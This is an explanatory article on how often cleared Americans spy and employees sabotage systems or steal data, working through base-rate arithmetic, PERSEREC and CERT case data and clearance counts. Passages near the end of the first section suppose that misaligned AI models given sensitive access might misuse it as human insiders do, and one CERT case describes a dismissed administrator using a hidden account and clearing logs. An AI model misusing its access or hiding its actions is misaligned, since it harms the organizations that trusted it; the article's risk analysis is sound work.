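# Insider Threat Base Rates from Espionage, Sabotage and Data Theft, and Whether They Apply to AI Systems

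## What an insider is and what a base rate measures

An insider is a person or system that could use its authorized access to harm the organization that granted it. Every government that keeps secrets has insiders, and so does every company with a customer database or a control room. Most never betray anyone, but a few sell documents to a foreign intelligence service, wreck equipment, or take product designs to a competitor. Insiders can do a great deal of damage because locks and passwords are meant to stop people without access.

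A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined period, before anything is known about a particular individual. A security officer needs a base rate to decide how much to spend on monitoring or how far to trust an alarm. Two analysts who agree on the facts of every case can still calculate base rates that differ by a factor of ten because they count different things.

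### Access and its misuse

Some definitions of "insider" are based on access and others on misuse. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources, including a repair person with a badge. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022), from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied insider cases since 2001, uses nearly the same definition. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider by misuse, as "a person who exploits, or has the intention to exploit, their legitimate access". It switched to the access definition in May 2023, partly because the old wording did not distinguish the whole workforce from the few who turn against their organization.

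In an agency of 100,000 people where 20 are spying, there are 100,000 insiders by the new definition and 20 by the old one. NPSA's own data studies of 2009 and 2013 used the old one. The new definition, based on access, is more convenient for measuring rates because it includes everyone who could have committed the act. The act then needs a separate term, so "insider incident" here means a deliberate misuse of authorized access through espionage, sabotage or data theft.

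Espionage is the covert collection of secrets to benefit someone else, usually a foreign government. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to Moscow. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, software or operations. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. Data theft is taking information for one's own use or profit. Osterritter describes a research scientist who downloaded 38,000 documents containing trade secrets before going to work for a competitor.

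Leaks are hard to place in these categories. A leaker deliberately discloses secrets to the media. Chelsea Manning, for example, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets while she was a US Army intelligence analyst. A leak need not involve a foreign intelligence service, but US prosecutors have charged leakers under the Espionage Act, so a list of espionage convictions may well include them. Other cases fit more than one category. Osterritter describes a computer engineer whom a foreign firm had hired to develop software. Officers arrested the engineer at an airport, about to board a flight out of the US with $600 million worth of trade secrets. Analysts would disagree about whether to count this as data theft or economic espionage.

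Any count of betrayals has to leave out accidents. CISA gives the example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. It separates accidents from negligence, where the employee knows the rule and ignores it, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Both fall within CISA's definition of insider threat, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A published total of "insider incidents" may therefore consist largely of mistakes. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that Carl Windsor, security chief at the vendor Fortinet, believes most insider data loss is routine negligence. Some definitions also include fraud, corruption and workplace violence, which raises the total further.

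### Clearance and vetting

Governments try to screen out likely betrayers before granting access. A security clearance is a formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level, which in the United States means Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about such things as debts, drug use, foreign contacts and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and officials judge the results against common adjudicative guidelines. Checks continue after the clearance is granted. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, cites the continuous vetting of cleared staff and the monitoring of user activity on classified networks. Clearance holders may see a particular file only if they also need it for their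 job, so the cleared population (everyone who holds a clearance) is larger than the group that sees secrets in a given week.

Vetting also affects every figure drawn from cleared people. Such a figure measures how often people betray their employer after screening and under supervision, with prison as the likely penalty, rather than how trustworthy people are in general. It also doesn't show how much of the result is due to vetting. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence institute RUSI, describes personnel security as a field of customs and practices, many with little solid evidence behind them.

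### New cases, current cases and how long they last

A count of cases means little without the size of the population. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, an epidemiology textbook chapter, compares 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. The city has a hundred times as many cases, but the outbreak is worse in the town, where about half of the 2,000 or so residents are sick.

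Epidemiologists use prevalence and incidence to relate cases to a population, and both measures apply to betrayal without much difficulty. Prevalence is the share of a population engaged in betrayal at one moment. Textbooks often define a base rate as a prevalence. OnlineStatBook's *Base Rate* defines it as the true proportion of a population with some condition, and gives schizophrenia, at about 1 percent, as the example. Incidence is the number of new cases per person-year, where a person-year is one person holding access for one year.

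Incidence is calculated per person-year because people join and leave at different times. In Oregon State University's worked example, researchers follow ten people for a year, but some join late, some drop out, and three fall ill, after which they can no longer become new cases. The ten contribute 87 person-months at risk instead of the possible 120, so the incidence is 3/87 per person-month, or about 0.41 per person-year.

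A simple formula connects prevalence and incidence. Imagine an agency with 100,000 cleared employees that replaces everyone who leaves. Each year four employees begin spying, and each goes on for five years until an arrest, a retirement or a change of heart puts an end to it. On any given day the active spies are those who started within the last five years, four from each year:

number active = new cases per year × average duration = 4 × 5 = 20

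The spies need not all last equally long. Suppose that two of each year's four give up after one year and the other two carry on for nine. The average is still five years. On a given day there are 2 × 1 = 2 short-lived spies and 2 × 9 = 18 long-lived ones, which again makes 20. (Half of those who start are long-lived, but nine-tenths of those active are.)

Dividing by the size of the agency turns this into rates. Incidence is 4 per 100,000 person-years, prevalence is 20 per 100,000 people, or 0.02 percent, and the relation becomes

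prevalence = incidence × average duration

Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. In *Little's Law*, Weisstein and Stover give the example of a college that admits 6,000 students a year. Students stay an average of two years, so the college has 12,000 enrolled.

According to HealthKnowledge's *Measures of disease frequency and disease burden*, a British public health text, the formula holds approximately when the population is in a steady state and prevalence is below about 10 percent. Prevalence must be low because people who are already cases cannot become new ones. The exact version corrects for this by replacing prevalence P with P/(1 − P), but at 0.02 percent the difference is negligible. The steady-state condition is more troublesome. If the invented agency had opened last year with no spies on its staff, and each new spy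 lasted five years, it would have 4 active spies after one year, 8 after two, and its full 20 only after five, so an early count would understate the number it would eventually have.

Very different situations can produce the same prevalence. An agency where 20 people turn each year, and where the security office catches each of them after one year, also has 20 active spies. Its problem is whom it hires or how it treats them, whereas the agency with four new spies a year has a detection problem. Prevalence can also change while the rate of new cases stays the same. According to Oregon State University's chapter, when effective treatment for HIV became common in 1996, the number of people living with the virus rose although the rate of new infections held steady, because patients survived longer. Similarly, if spies learn to hide better, the number of active spies rises even if the number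 of people who turn each year stays the same.

The "duration" of a case can mean either how long the insider was active or how long the betrayal went undetected, counted from the first act. An employee who spies for two years, stops, and is arrested ten years later was active for two years and undetected for twelve. Multiplying new cases per year by time active gives the number of people spying now. Using time undetected instead also counts people who have stopped, some of them long ago, but have not been discovered.

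### Four choices behind every rate

Stating a rate requires deciding which acts count, who belongs to the population, what period to cover and whether to accept only proven cases. The invented agency shows how much these choices affect the rate. Over ten years, 40 of its employees begin spying. Courts eventually convict 12 of them, the agency eases out another 8 on strong suspicion without charges, and nobody ever finds the other 20. Another 60 employees take files to a new job. Only 25,000 of the 100,000 cleared staff ever handle secrets, and all the spies are among those 25,000.

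| Acts counted | Population | Cases accepted | Cases / person-years | Rate per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | All cleared staff | Convictions | 12 / 1,000,000 | 1.2 |
| Espionage | All cleared staff | Convictions and forced exits | 20 / 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Espionage | All cleared staff | Every real case | 40 / 1,000,000 | 4 |
| Espionage | Staff who handle secrets | Convictions | 12 / 250,000 | 4.8 |
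| Espionage and data theft | All cleared staff | Every real case | 100 / 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Espionage | Staff who handle secrets | Every real case | 40 / 250,000 | 16 |

Every row is correct, and the highest rate is more than thirteen times the lowest.

In epidemiology, a rate comes out too low when the population includes people who are not at risk, according to HealthKnowledge. For example, a clerk who holds a clearance but never sees classified material has little secret information to sell. If a government publishes only its total number of clearances, an analyst has to use that figure and remember that the resulting rate is too low.

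An incidence of 4 per 100,000 person-years is low, but it adds up to 120 per 100,000 over a thirty-year career, or about one employee in 830. This conversion assumes that the risk is the same in every year of a career. Person-years can hide differences in risk between years, because a hundred people watched for one month contribute the same total as one person watched for a hundred months. The cases and the person-years must also come from the same period. Oregon State University's chapter warns against counting the healthy years that people in a study lived before it began, because that leaves out everyone who fell ill in those years and never qualified to join. An analyst makes the same mistake by adding up the past service of today's employees and leaving out the colleagues whom the agency caught and dismissed.

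A conviction is a demanding standard of proof. Requiring one keeps out innocent people, but it also leaves out spies whom a government chose not to prosecute, perhaps because a trial would have exposed more secrets. Counting suspected cases brings back some of those spies, but also adds some people who did nothing. Neither standard accounts for the undetected share, the fraction of real cases that never become known, which is half in the invented agency. For a real agency, nobody can fill in the rows marked "every real case" by counting. Martin and Mercer write in the RUSI commentary that the most capable insiders may never be found.

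### Choosing a reference class

Even a carefully built base rate depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and a new case always belongs to several classes. A network administrator at an intelligence agency is a cleared person, a government employee and a system administrator, and the frequency of betrayal may differ in each group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects most interpretations of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. His partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so that the administrator has a chance of betrayal only relative to a stated class. He concedes that this leaves open which class to rely on. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer past cases, sometimes none.

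Organizations have begun to give AI models access to sensitive networks and documents, and want to know how often a model might misuse that access through misalignment, which means pursuing ends that its developer or deployer did not intend. These systems have a short record, so people who estimate the risk look to human insiders, whose record goes back decades. The situations are similar because in both, an organization trusts an insider or a model that it cannot fully inspect and that may be hiding something. Some, including Pistillo and colleagues, would treat AI models as insiders outright. It is disputed whether human rates apply to AI models. Human rates come from separate people who each made their own decision, while all the instances (running copies) of a model share the same trained weights, so it is not obvious what unit should replace the person-year.

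## Calculating how often cleared Americans are caught spying

The United States publishes both figures needed to calculate an espionage rate. A Defense Department research center tracks Americans known to have spied, and the government counted clearance holders for most of the 2010s. Dividing the yearly number of known cases by the number of clearance holders gives roughly one case a year for every two or three million cleared people, but both figures have gaps.

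### The PERSEREC database

John Walker, a cryptographic radioman in the US Navy, had spied for about twenty years when the authorities caught him in 1985. They arrested eleven Americans for espionage that year. On the advice of a commission on security practices that followed, the Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, and the center has collected espionage cases ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 American citizens who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Earlier reports in the series covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008.

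The cases come from open sources such as newspapers, magazines, biographies and other researchers' case histories. PERSEREC's staff looked in classified investigative files for missing details, but most of what they recorded is unclassified. To enter the database, a person must meet one of five criteria:

1. A court convicted the person of espionage, of conspiring to commit it or of attempting it, or the person admitted intending to commit it.
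2. Prosecutors charged the person with espionage, but he or she committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over.
3. Clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage existed, but nobody prosecuted. Some of these people defected or died. The government let others retire, gave them immunity, exchanged them or discharged them from the military.
4. Clear evidence existed and prosecutors first brought espionage-related charges, but they settled for a lesser offense, such as mishandling classified information, in a plea bargain.
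5. Prosecutors charged the person with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and there is evidence that he or she collected information and passed it to that power, or meant to.

These rules are broader than a conviction standard, which would exclude defectors and some people who made plea bargains. They also include people who never delivered a secret. About a quarter of those who began spying after 1990 had passed nothing when the authorities stopped them, and others dealt only with undercover agents. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, left thumb drives of classified information for the FBI, believing they were going to a Russian. So a "known case" is someone caught spying or trying to spy.

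Herbig groups people by the year they began, not the year of their arrest, and records whether they held a clearance at that point.

| Began spying | People | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Cleared cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 1.4 |

### What the database leaves out

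Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly cases the government has not made public, and more that nobody has uncovered. The count is probably least complete for the latest years, because someone who began spying in 2012 had only three years to get caught before it closed. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer at several US government agencies. The public learned of her case only in 2013, when the authorities unsealed her indictment. She is one of 36 people whom PERSEREC added after its 2008 report, and several of the others had also begun spying long before that report.

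Some omissions are matters of judgment. Herbig discusses Edward Snowden, who disclosed a large store of National Security Agency documents in 2013, when she covers leaks, but her categories add up to 67 without him. He fled and no court has tried him, but the third criterion covers defectors, so another coder might well have included him. Herbig codes only one of the 209 people as an economic spy, so the database contains little about trade secrets and is of little use for studying data theft from companies.

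The count also depends on what prosecutors choose to pursue. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade. Herbig suggests this is because the espionage statutes demand stricter proof of the defendant's state of mind. Leak prosecutions were rare before 2009, when the Obama administration took office, and it brought at least a dozen. Either kind of case could become more common because the Justice Department changed its policy, even if cleared people betrayed secrets no more often than before.

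### From 67 people to a rate

The calculation starts with the 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, because their cases are the closest to present conditions. Of these, 29 (43 percent) held no clearance when they began. They include a truck driver, a pizza parlor clerk and Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military hardware who offered a fighter jet to a man he believed was buying for Iran. Excluding these 29 and one person whose clearance status is unknown leaves 37.

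The period from the start of 1990 to the end of 2015 is 26 years long:

37 cases ÷ 26 years = 1.42 cases per year

The next step is to divide by the average number of people who held clearances in those years. Nobody knows that number well. A range of 2.5 to 4.5 million covers most of the plausible values, and gives

1.42 ÷ 4.5 million = 0.32 cases per million person-years

1.42 ÷ 2.5 million = 0.57 cases per million person-years

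Over a thirty-year career, these rates add up to between 9.5 and 17 cases per million people, or about one in 105,000 to one in 59,000. A typical organization with 10,000 cleared staff would have a known spy once every 175 to 315 years.

Chance adds some uncertainty even if the population figure is exactly right. If spies start independently of one another, an observed count of 37 is consistent with a true average of about 26 to 51 over the same period, or 1 to 2 cases a year. The real margin is somewhat wider because some spies recruit others. For example, Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, and both are in the database.

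Removing everyone without a current clearance is also a little too strict. Six of the 29 had once held clearances and either sold what they remembered or had kept documents to sell. One of them, Hoffman, had retired from the Navy the year before his arrest. CISA's definition of an insider includes people who used to have access. Using that definition brings the count to 43 cases, which raises the rate by a sixth. The population should then include former clearance holders too, but the official reports give no total for them.

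### How many people hold clearances

For most of the period that Herbig covers, the government could not say how many people it had cleared. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees clearances across the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, an ODNI official told a House subcommittee in December 2010 that his staff could look up any one person's clearance but could not produce a precise total, because the databases served a different purpose.

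The first official count, released in 2011, was more than 4.2 million clearances for 2010, over a million more than earlier estimates. A year later, ODNI raised that figure to 4.7 million (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Later counts peaked in 2013 and then fell.

| Date | People holding clearances |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.7 million (first reported as 4.2 million) |
| October 2011 | 4.86 million |
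| October 2012 | 4,917,751 |
| 2013 | 5.1 million |
| End of fiscal 2015 | 4,249,053 |
| End of fiscal 2016 | just over 4 million |
| October 2018 | 4,074,815 |
| October 2019 | 4,243,937 |

The 2012 figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and the 2013 and 2015 figures come from its *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The 2016 figure comes from a Federation of American Scientists (2018) note on a report that the government released late and only in part. The last two rows come from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which was still the most recent government-wide count when ClearanceJobs (2022), a news site for cleared workers, wrote about the subject.

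More recent numbers have to come from continuous vetting, the automated record checks that have replaced periodic reinvestigation. An official said that about four million clearance holders were enrolled, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background checks, gives a figure of about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors for fiscal 2025 in its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Neither number is a count of clearances, because DCSA also vets people in positions of public trust who never see secrets, and some agencies use a separate system that ODNI runs. ExecutiveGov reported that in September 2026 a DCSA official put enrollment at about 948,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of about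 3.8 million. Around 4 million is probably a safe figure for the present.

The number of cleared Americans is harder to estimate for the years before 2010. The first official count exceeded earlier estimates by more than a million, so those estimates must have been about 3.2 million or lower. If they were right, the average for 1990 to 2015 was near the middle of the range. If they were too low by as much as the official count suggests, the average was nearer the top of the range, or slightly above it. Numbers for the Cold War are even less certain, and the Federation of American Scientists thought more Americans might have held clearances at some points in that period than in 2012.

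Official totals also include people who have left, which lowers the calculated espionage rate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared clearances with staff numbers in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) and found that five parts of the Defense Department listed more employees as eligible to see secrets than they employed. Officials said this could be because the database was slow to drop people who had left. The department's figures still include people who have left but remain eligible, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

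A second audit, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), checked what seven agencies had reported to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. Of 28 statistics on the size of the cleared workforce, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete, and nine of the inaccurate ones were off by half or more. These errors can't be applied directly to the 2019 total, because ODNI compiled it from three clearance databases after removing duplicates, but that total is still best treated as approximate.

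### How the answer moves with the definition

Holding the population fixed at ODNI's 2019 count of 4.24 million makes it easier to see how each choice affects the rate. At that population, the 37 cases involving cleared people come to 0.34 per million person-years.

In October 2019, 1,294,181 clearance holders were not "in access", meaning that they were eligible to receive classified information if the need arose but were not receiving any. Counting only the 2,949,756 people with access raises the rate to 0.48. That assumes the same proportion had access throughout 1990 to 2015, which is doubtful. In fiscal 2014 the government cut the cleared population by 12.3 percent, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015), most of those it dropped had no access. A cut of that size raises the rate per clearance holder by 14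 percent even if the number of spies stays the same.

The level of clearance matters more. Of the 37, 26 held Top Secret clearances and 11 held Secret ones. ODNI counted 1.38 million people at the Top Secret level in 2019 and 2.86 million at the lower levels, which gives rates of 0.72 per million person-years for Top Secret and 0.15 for the lower levels. People with Top Secret clearances were about five times as likely to become known spies. They have more valuable information to sell, and foreign services have more reason to approach them. They may also be watched more closely, in which case part of the difference is that more of their spying is detected.

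Counting all 67 people, with or without clearances, gives a rate of 0.61. Counting all 209 since 1947 gives 0.71, but that figure mixes cleared and uncleared people and relies on a population nobody measured before 2010. Six of the seven leakers in the latest group are not on Herbig's list of people without clearances, so they are included in the cleared rate. Excluding them, to count only spying for foreign recipients, lowers that rate from 0.34 to about 0.28.

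| Cases | Population | Cases per year | Rate per million person-years | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, began 1990–2015 | 4.24 million eligible | 1.42 | 0.34 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Cleared, began 1990–2015 | 2.95 million with access | 1.42 | 0.48 | 1 in 69,000 |
| Top Secret, began 1990–2015 | 1.38 million | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1 in 46,000 |
| All who began 1990–2015 | 4.24 million eligible | 2.58 | 0.61 | 1 in 55,000 |
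| All 209, 1947–2015 | 4.24 million eligible | 3.03 | 0.71 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Cleared, began 1980–1989 | 4.24 million eligible | 5.00 | 1.18 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Serving CIA officer, began 1990–2015 | about 20,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 1 in 17,000 |

The CIA row counts one person, Jim Nicholson, a station chief and trainer of new officers who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. It excludes two other former CIA officers in the group, Douglas Groat and John Kiriakou, because they had no clearance when they began. The agency does not publish its headcount, but it was about 21,500 in 2013, according to the intelligence budget that Snowden leaked. Assuming an average of 20,000 people over 26 years gives 520,000 person-years, so one case is a rate of 1.9 per million person-years.

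With one case, the true rate could be close to zero or as high as about 11 per million. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. Aldrich Ames, the best-known CIA spy of the period, began spying in 1985, and moving the start back five years to include him raises the estimate to 3.2 per million. An analyst who picks the CIA as a reference class has probably heard of Ames and may have picked it for that reason, which would bias the result upward. The agency's rate may well be several times the national one because its officers know so much, but one or two cases are too few to show this.

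### Whether the rate has changed

In Herbig's data, 50 cleared people began spying in the 1980s. At the later rate of 1.42 a year, about 14 would have. Chance cannot explain so large a difference. A larger cleared population might explain a little of it, but it would have had to be more than three times as large as it was later to explain all of it. Herbig describes an influx of young military personnel, many of whom failed at espionage. Whatever drew them in, the rate can more than triple and then fall back, so an average over 1947 to 2015 describes no particular period well.

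Her data stop in 2015. Since then, courts have convicted at least 13 Americans who held clearances when they began spying or leaking. Six of them passed information to foreign recipients or to FBI agents posing as them: the FBI technician Kun Shan Chun, the military linguist Mariam Thompson, the Navy engineer Jonathan Toebbe, the Army analyst Korbein Schultz, and the sailors Wenheng Zhao and Jinchao Wei. The other seven leaked to the press or online: Terry Albury, Reality Winner, Henry Frese, Daniel Hale, Joshua Schulte, Jack Teixeira and Asif Rahman. The count excludes three former CIA officers convicted in the same years, Kevin Mallory, Jerry Lee and Alexander Ma, because they no longer held clearances when they began spying.

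At the 1990–2015 rate of 0.34 cases per million person-years, we would expect between 15 and 16 cases among roughly 4.1 million people in the eleven years from 2016 to 2026, though chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 8 to 24. The list has 13, a similar rate of 0.29 per million person-years. The true number is higher because the list covers only well-publicized convictions. The list is therefore good evidence that known espionage has not become much rarer, but weaker evidence that it has not become more common.

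The 13 are also grouped by when they were convicted, while Herbig's cases are grouped by when they began. The cases of at least two of the 13, Chun and Hale, began before 2016, so they belong in her latest group and would raise it from 37 to 39. More cases that began before 2016 will probably surface.

### Clearance revocations and nuclear removals

Known espionage is a very narrow measure of failed trust. The government revokes the clearances of people it no longer trusts far more often than it catches spies. GAO's 2014 audit gives yearly totals of these revocations for the Defense Department and for contractors across the government.

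| Fiscal year | Military and civilian employees | Contractors | Total revocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,719 | 529 | 2,248 |
| 2010 | 2,501 | 415 | 2,916 |
| 2011 | 3,789 | 498 | 4,287 |
| 2012 | 4,530 | 528 | 5,058 |
| 2013 | 3,607 | 529 | 4,136 |

GAO declined to turn these figures into percentages because it did not trust the department's count of clearance holders. Dividing the department's 4,136 revocations in 2013 by the 5.1 million people who held clearances across the whole government shows that its rate was at least 0.08 percent, or about 800 per million. The Department of Homeland Security had better data. It revoked 113 clearances among about 125,000 eligible employees, a rate of 0.09 percent, or 900 per million, which is about 2,700 times the rate of known espionage.

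Very few of these people had anything to do with spying. The reasons for the 2013 revocations at the Defense Department and its contractors included criminal conduct (2,768 times), drugs (1,697), money problems (1,495), foreign influence (233), mishandling of protected information (45) and doubtful allegiance to the United States (four). One revocation can have several reasons. Revocations for things like drug convictions are little help in estimating how common spying is.

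Revocation counts also depend heavily on administrative practice. Revocations for Army military personnel rose from 354 in 2009 to 3,092 in 2012, and soldiers' trustworthiness is unlikely to have changed that much in three years. Coast Guard revocations of military personnel rose from 27 to 75 between 2012 and 2013, and officials there attributed part of the increase to a new coding rule that counted some routine withdrawals as revocations. The counts also omit people who resign before a decision, which a Homeland Security lawyer told GAO was common. Neither department could say how many employees had received a notice proposing to revoke their clearance.

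Later figures combine revocations with denials, so they include applicants who never had access. The Defense Department denied or revoked an average of about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019 and 3,793 in 2020, according to records that a lawyer obtained and described in ClearanceJobs (2021). The lawyer attributed the drop to the pandemic, which had slowed decisions. Before denying or revoking a contractor's clearance, the government issues a statement of reasons that sets out its case. The office that hears contractors' appeals legally reviewed about 2,000 of these statements in fiscal 2024, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2024), a government and industry committee on contractor security.

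Continuous vetting alerts are an even looser measure. An alert may concern an arrest or a debt, and sometimes the employee has already reported it. According to the Performance Accountability Council's 2026 report, the number of alert cases awaiting resolution by investigators grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, partly because cases arrived faster than investigators closed them. The 27,000 cases are equivalent to 0.6 percent of the about 4.18 million people under vetting. Because this figure is a backlog at one moment, it resembles a prevalence and can't be compared with yearly revocations as a rate of new problems.

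The strictest American standard applies to people who work with nuclear weapons. The military's Personnel Reliability Program requires them to be dependable as well as loyal, and commanders can remove them for drinking, drug use, negligence or psychological problems. According to Defense Department figures, commanders removed about 5,000 people a year from 1975 to 1977, out of 115,000 to 120,000 in the program. That is about 4 percent a year, or 40,000 per million, over 100,000 times the rate of known espionage among cleared people. These figures are half a century old and come from a period of widespread drug use in the armed forces, so the present rate may be quite different.

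The removal and revocation figures are the right starting point for estimating how often vetted people become unfit for sensitive work, but they are far too high for estimating deliberate betrayal. The espionage rate of about 0.3 to 0.6 per million person-years is a better starting point for that, though it is a minimum because it counts only people who were caught.

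## Estimating how often employees sabotage systems or steal data

Ordinary employers don't issue clearances, so sabotage and data theft at companies have no equivalent of the government's count of clearance holders. Researchers rely instead on court cases, surveys that ask organizations whether they had an insider incident in the past year, and tallies of the causes of known data breaches. Only the surveys lead to a rate, roughly 120 incidents per million person-years of employment. That is hundreds of times the rate of known espionage, but the surveys count much milder acts than spying, and some accidents.

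### How CERT collects cases

CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), began collecting cases in 2001 for a study with the US Secret Service. The researchers gathered 150 cases, conducted interviews and used codebooks to record the same kinds of facts about each case (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006, *A Risk Mitigation Model*). The collection grew to more than 700 cases by 2012 (CERT, *Insider Threat Database Structure*), more than 1,500 by 2019 (SEI, *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition*) and over 3,000 by 2021 (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*).

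CERT codes both the technical and behavioral details of insider cases. SEI's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes a systems administrator who worked for a government agency through a contractor. A supervisor had raised concerns about the administrator's short temper. The contractor offered a full-time job, withdrew it after a failed drug test, dismissed the administrator on a Friday and neglected to tell the agency. Over the weekend, the administrator logged in remotely through an unauthorized account created earlier, disabled a server, changed passwords and cleared the error logs. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours, which cost $60,000. CERT codes the temper and dismissal as behavioral details, and the unauthorized account and cleared logs as technical ones.

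A case usually has to reach a court to enter the collection. In 2012 CERT required a guilty verdict or plea in the United States. By 2021 it also accepted people whom a civil court had found liable, and it had added unintentional incidents. Some analyses have stricter rules. SEI's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) uses only malicious, publicly documented US incidents, mostly from federal criminal courts, and leaves out dismissed or settled cases. Excluding those cases probably leaves out many thefts by departing employees, because an employer that gets its files back often has little reason to continue a lawsuit.

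The mix of crimes in CERT's cases has changed a great deal. Of 116 early cases that Cappelli and colleagues classified, 54 involved sabotage, 44 fraud and 40 theft of information, with some cases in more than one category. In the 2021 data, 994 of 1,079 cases involved only one type of crime (659 fraud, 189 theft of intellectual property and 146 sabotage), and the other 85 combined two or three types. Sabotage's share therefore fell from 47 percent of cases to at most 21 percent. CERT's researchers probably started with a particular interest in sabotage and later added many frauds, which courts document well. This explanation is more likely than such a large drop in employees' interest in sabotage.

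### Why a collection of cases gives a profile and not a rate

CERT's cases are most useful for describing how each crime usually happens. Cappelli and colleagues give these typical patterns:

| | Sabotage | Theft of information | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Former employee | Current employee, though almost half had accepted another job | Current employee |
| Job | Highly technical | Technical in over half of cases | Non-technical, not a manager |
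| Sex | Male | Male | Half men, half women |
| Motive | Revenge for a bad event at work | Money, entitlement or a grievance | Greed |
| Method | Remote access outside working hours, often through a hidden, shared or colleague's account | Own password during working hours, though half also used a compromised account | Own password and ordinary commands during working hours |

An employer can act on this table, for example by closing all of a system administrator's accounts on the day it dismisses them. But the table doesn't show what share of dismissed administrators attack their former employer. Working that out would require a count of all dismissed administrators, including those who never attacked.

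A trait can be common among insider criminals even if few people with that trait commit insider crimes. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal intellectual property from US organizations for a foreign beneficiary. In 21 of them, or about 70 percent, the thief was a scientist or engineer. But the United States employs several million scientists and engineers, and only a tiny share of them steal for a foreign company. Similarly, SEI's analysis of motives found signs of disgruntlement in 51 insiders, 34 of whom committed sabotage. The collection includes only criminals, so this two-thirds rate does not apply to disgruntled employees in general.

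Comparisons between industries have the same problem. In CERT's 2021 data, 28 percent of the victim organizations were in finance and insurance, an industry that employs about 5 percent of American workers. Bank staff may be more likely to commit insider crimes because they handle money, but banks also keep detailed records and report suspected fraud to the authorities, so more of their cases end up in federal court.

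An analyst could try to get a rate anyway by dividing CERT's cases by the whole American workforce. About 3,000 cases over twenty years is 150 a year, and the United States has roughly 150 million employees:

150 cases ÷ 150 million employees = 1 case per million employee-years

Sabotage accounts for at most about a fifth of these cases, or 0.2 per million. That is lower than the rate at which cleared Americans become known spies, 0.34 per million, which is hard to believe because ordinary employees are not vetted and have far less to fear from the law. The calculation fails because CERT did not try to find every case, and nobody knows what fraction it has. PERSEREC, by contrast, tries to include every publicly known American spy. SEI also warns that CERT's figures leave out insiders who were never detected.

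### Surveys of organizations

A survey avoids this problem by including organizations whether or not they had an incident. From 2004 to 2018, CERT, the Secret Service and *CSO*, a magazine for security executives, ran a survey now known as the US State of Cybercrime survey. Osterritter gives the share of organizations that experienced an insider incident in each of thirteen editions. The share shows no clear trend. It was 41 percent in 2004, peaked at 55 percent in 2006, fell to a low of 34 percent near the end of the series and finished at 45 percent, which is also the average.

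About 400 organizations took part each time, ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 10,000, according to SEI's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017). With a random sample of that size, chance could move the result by about five percentage points in either direction. The results varied by more than that, so either the risk changed or different kinds of organizations answered in different years. The sample was also not random. Organizations that had recently suffered an incident may have been more willing to respond, which would make the percentages too high.

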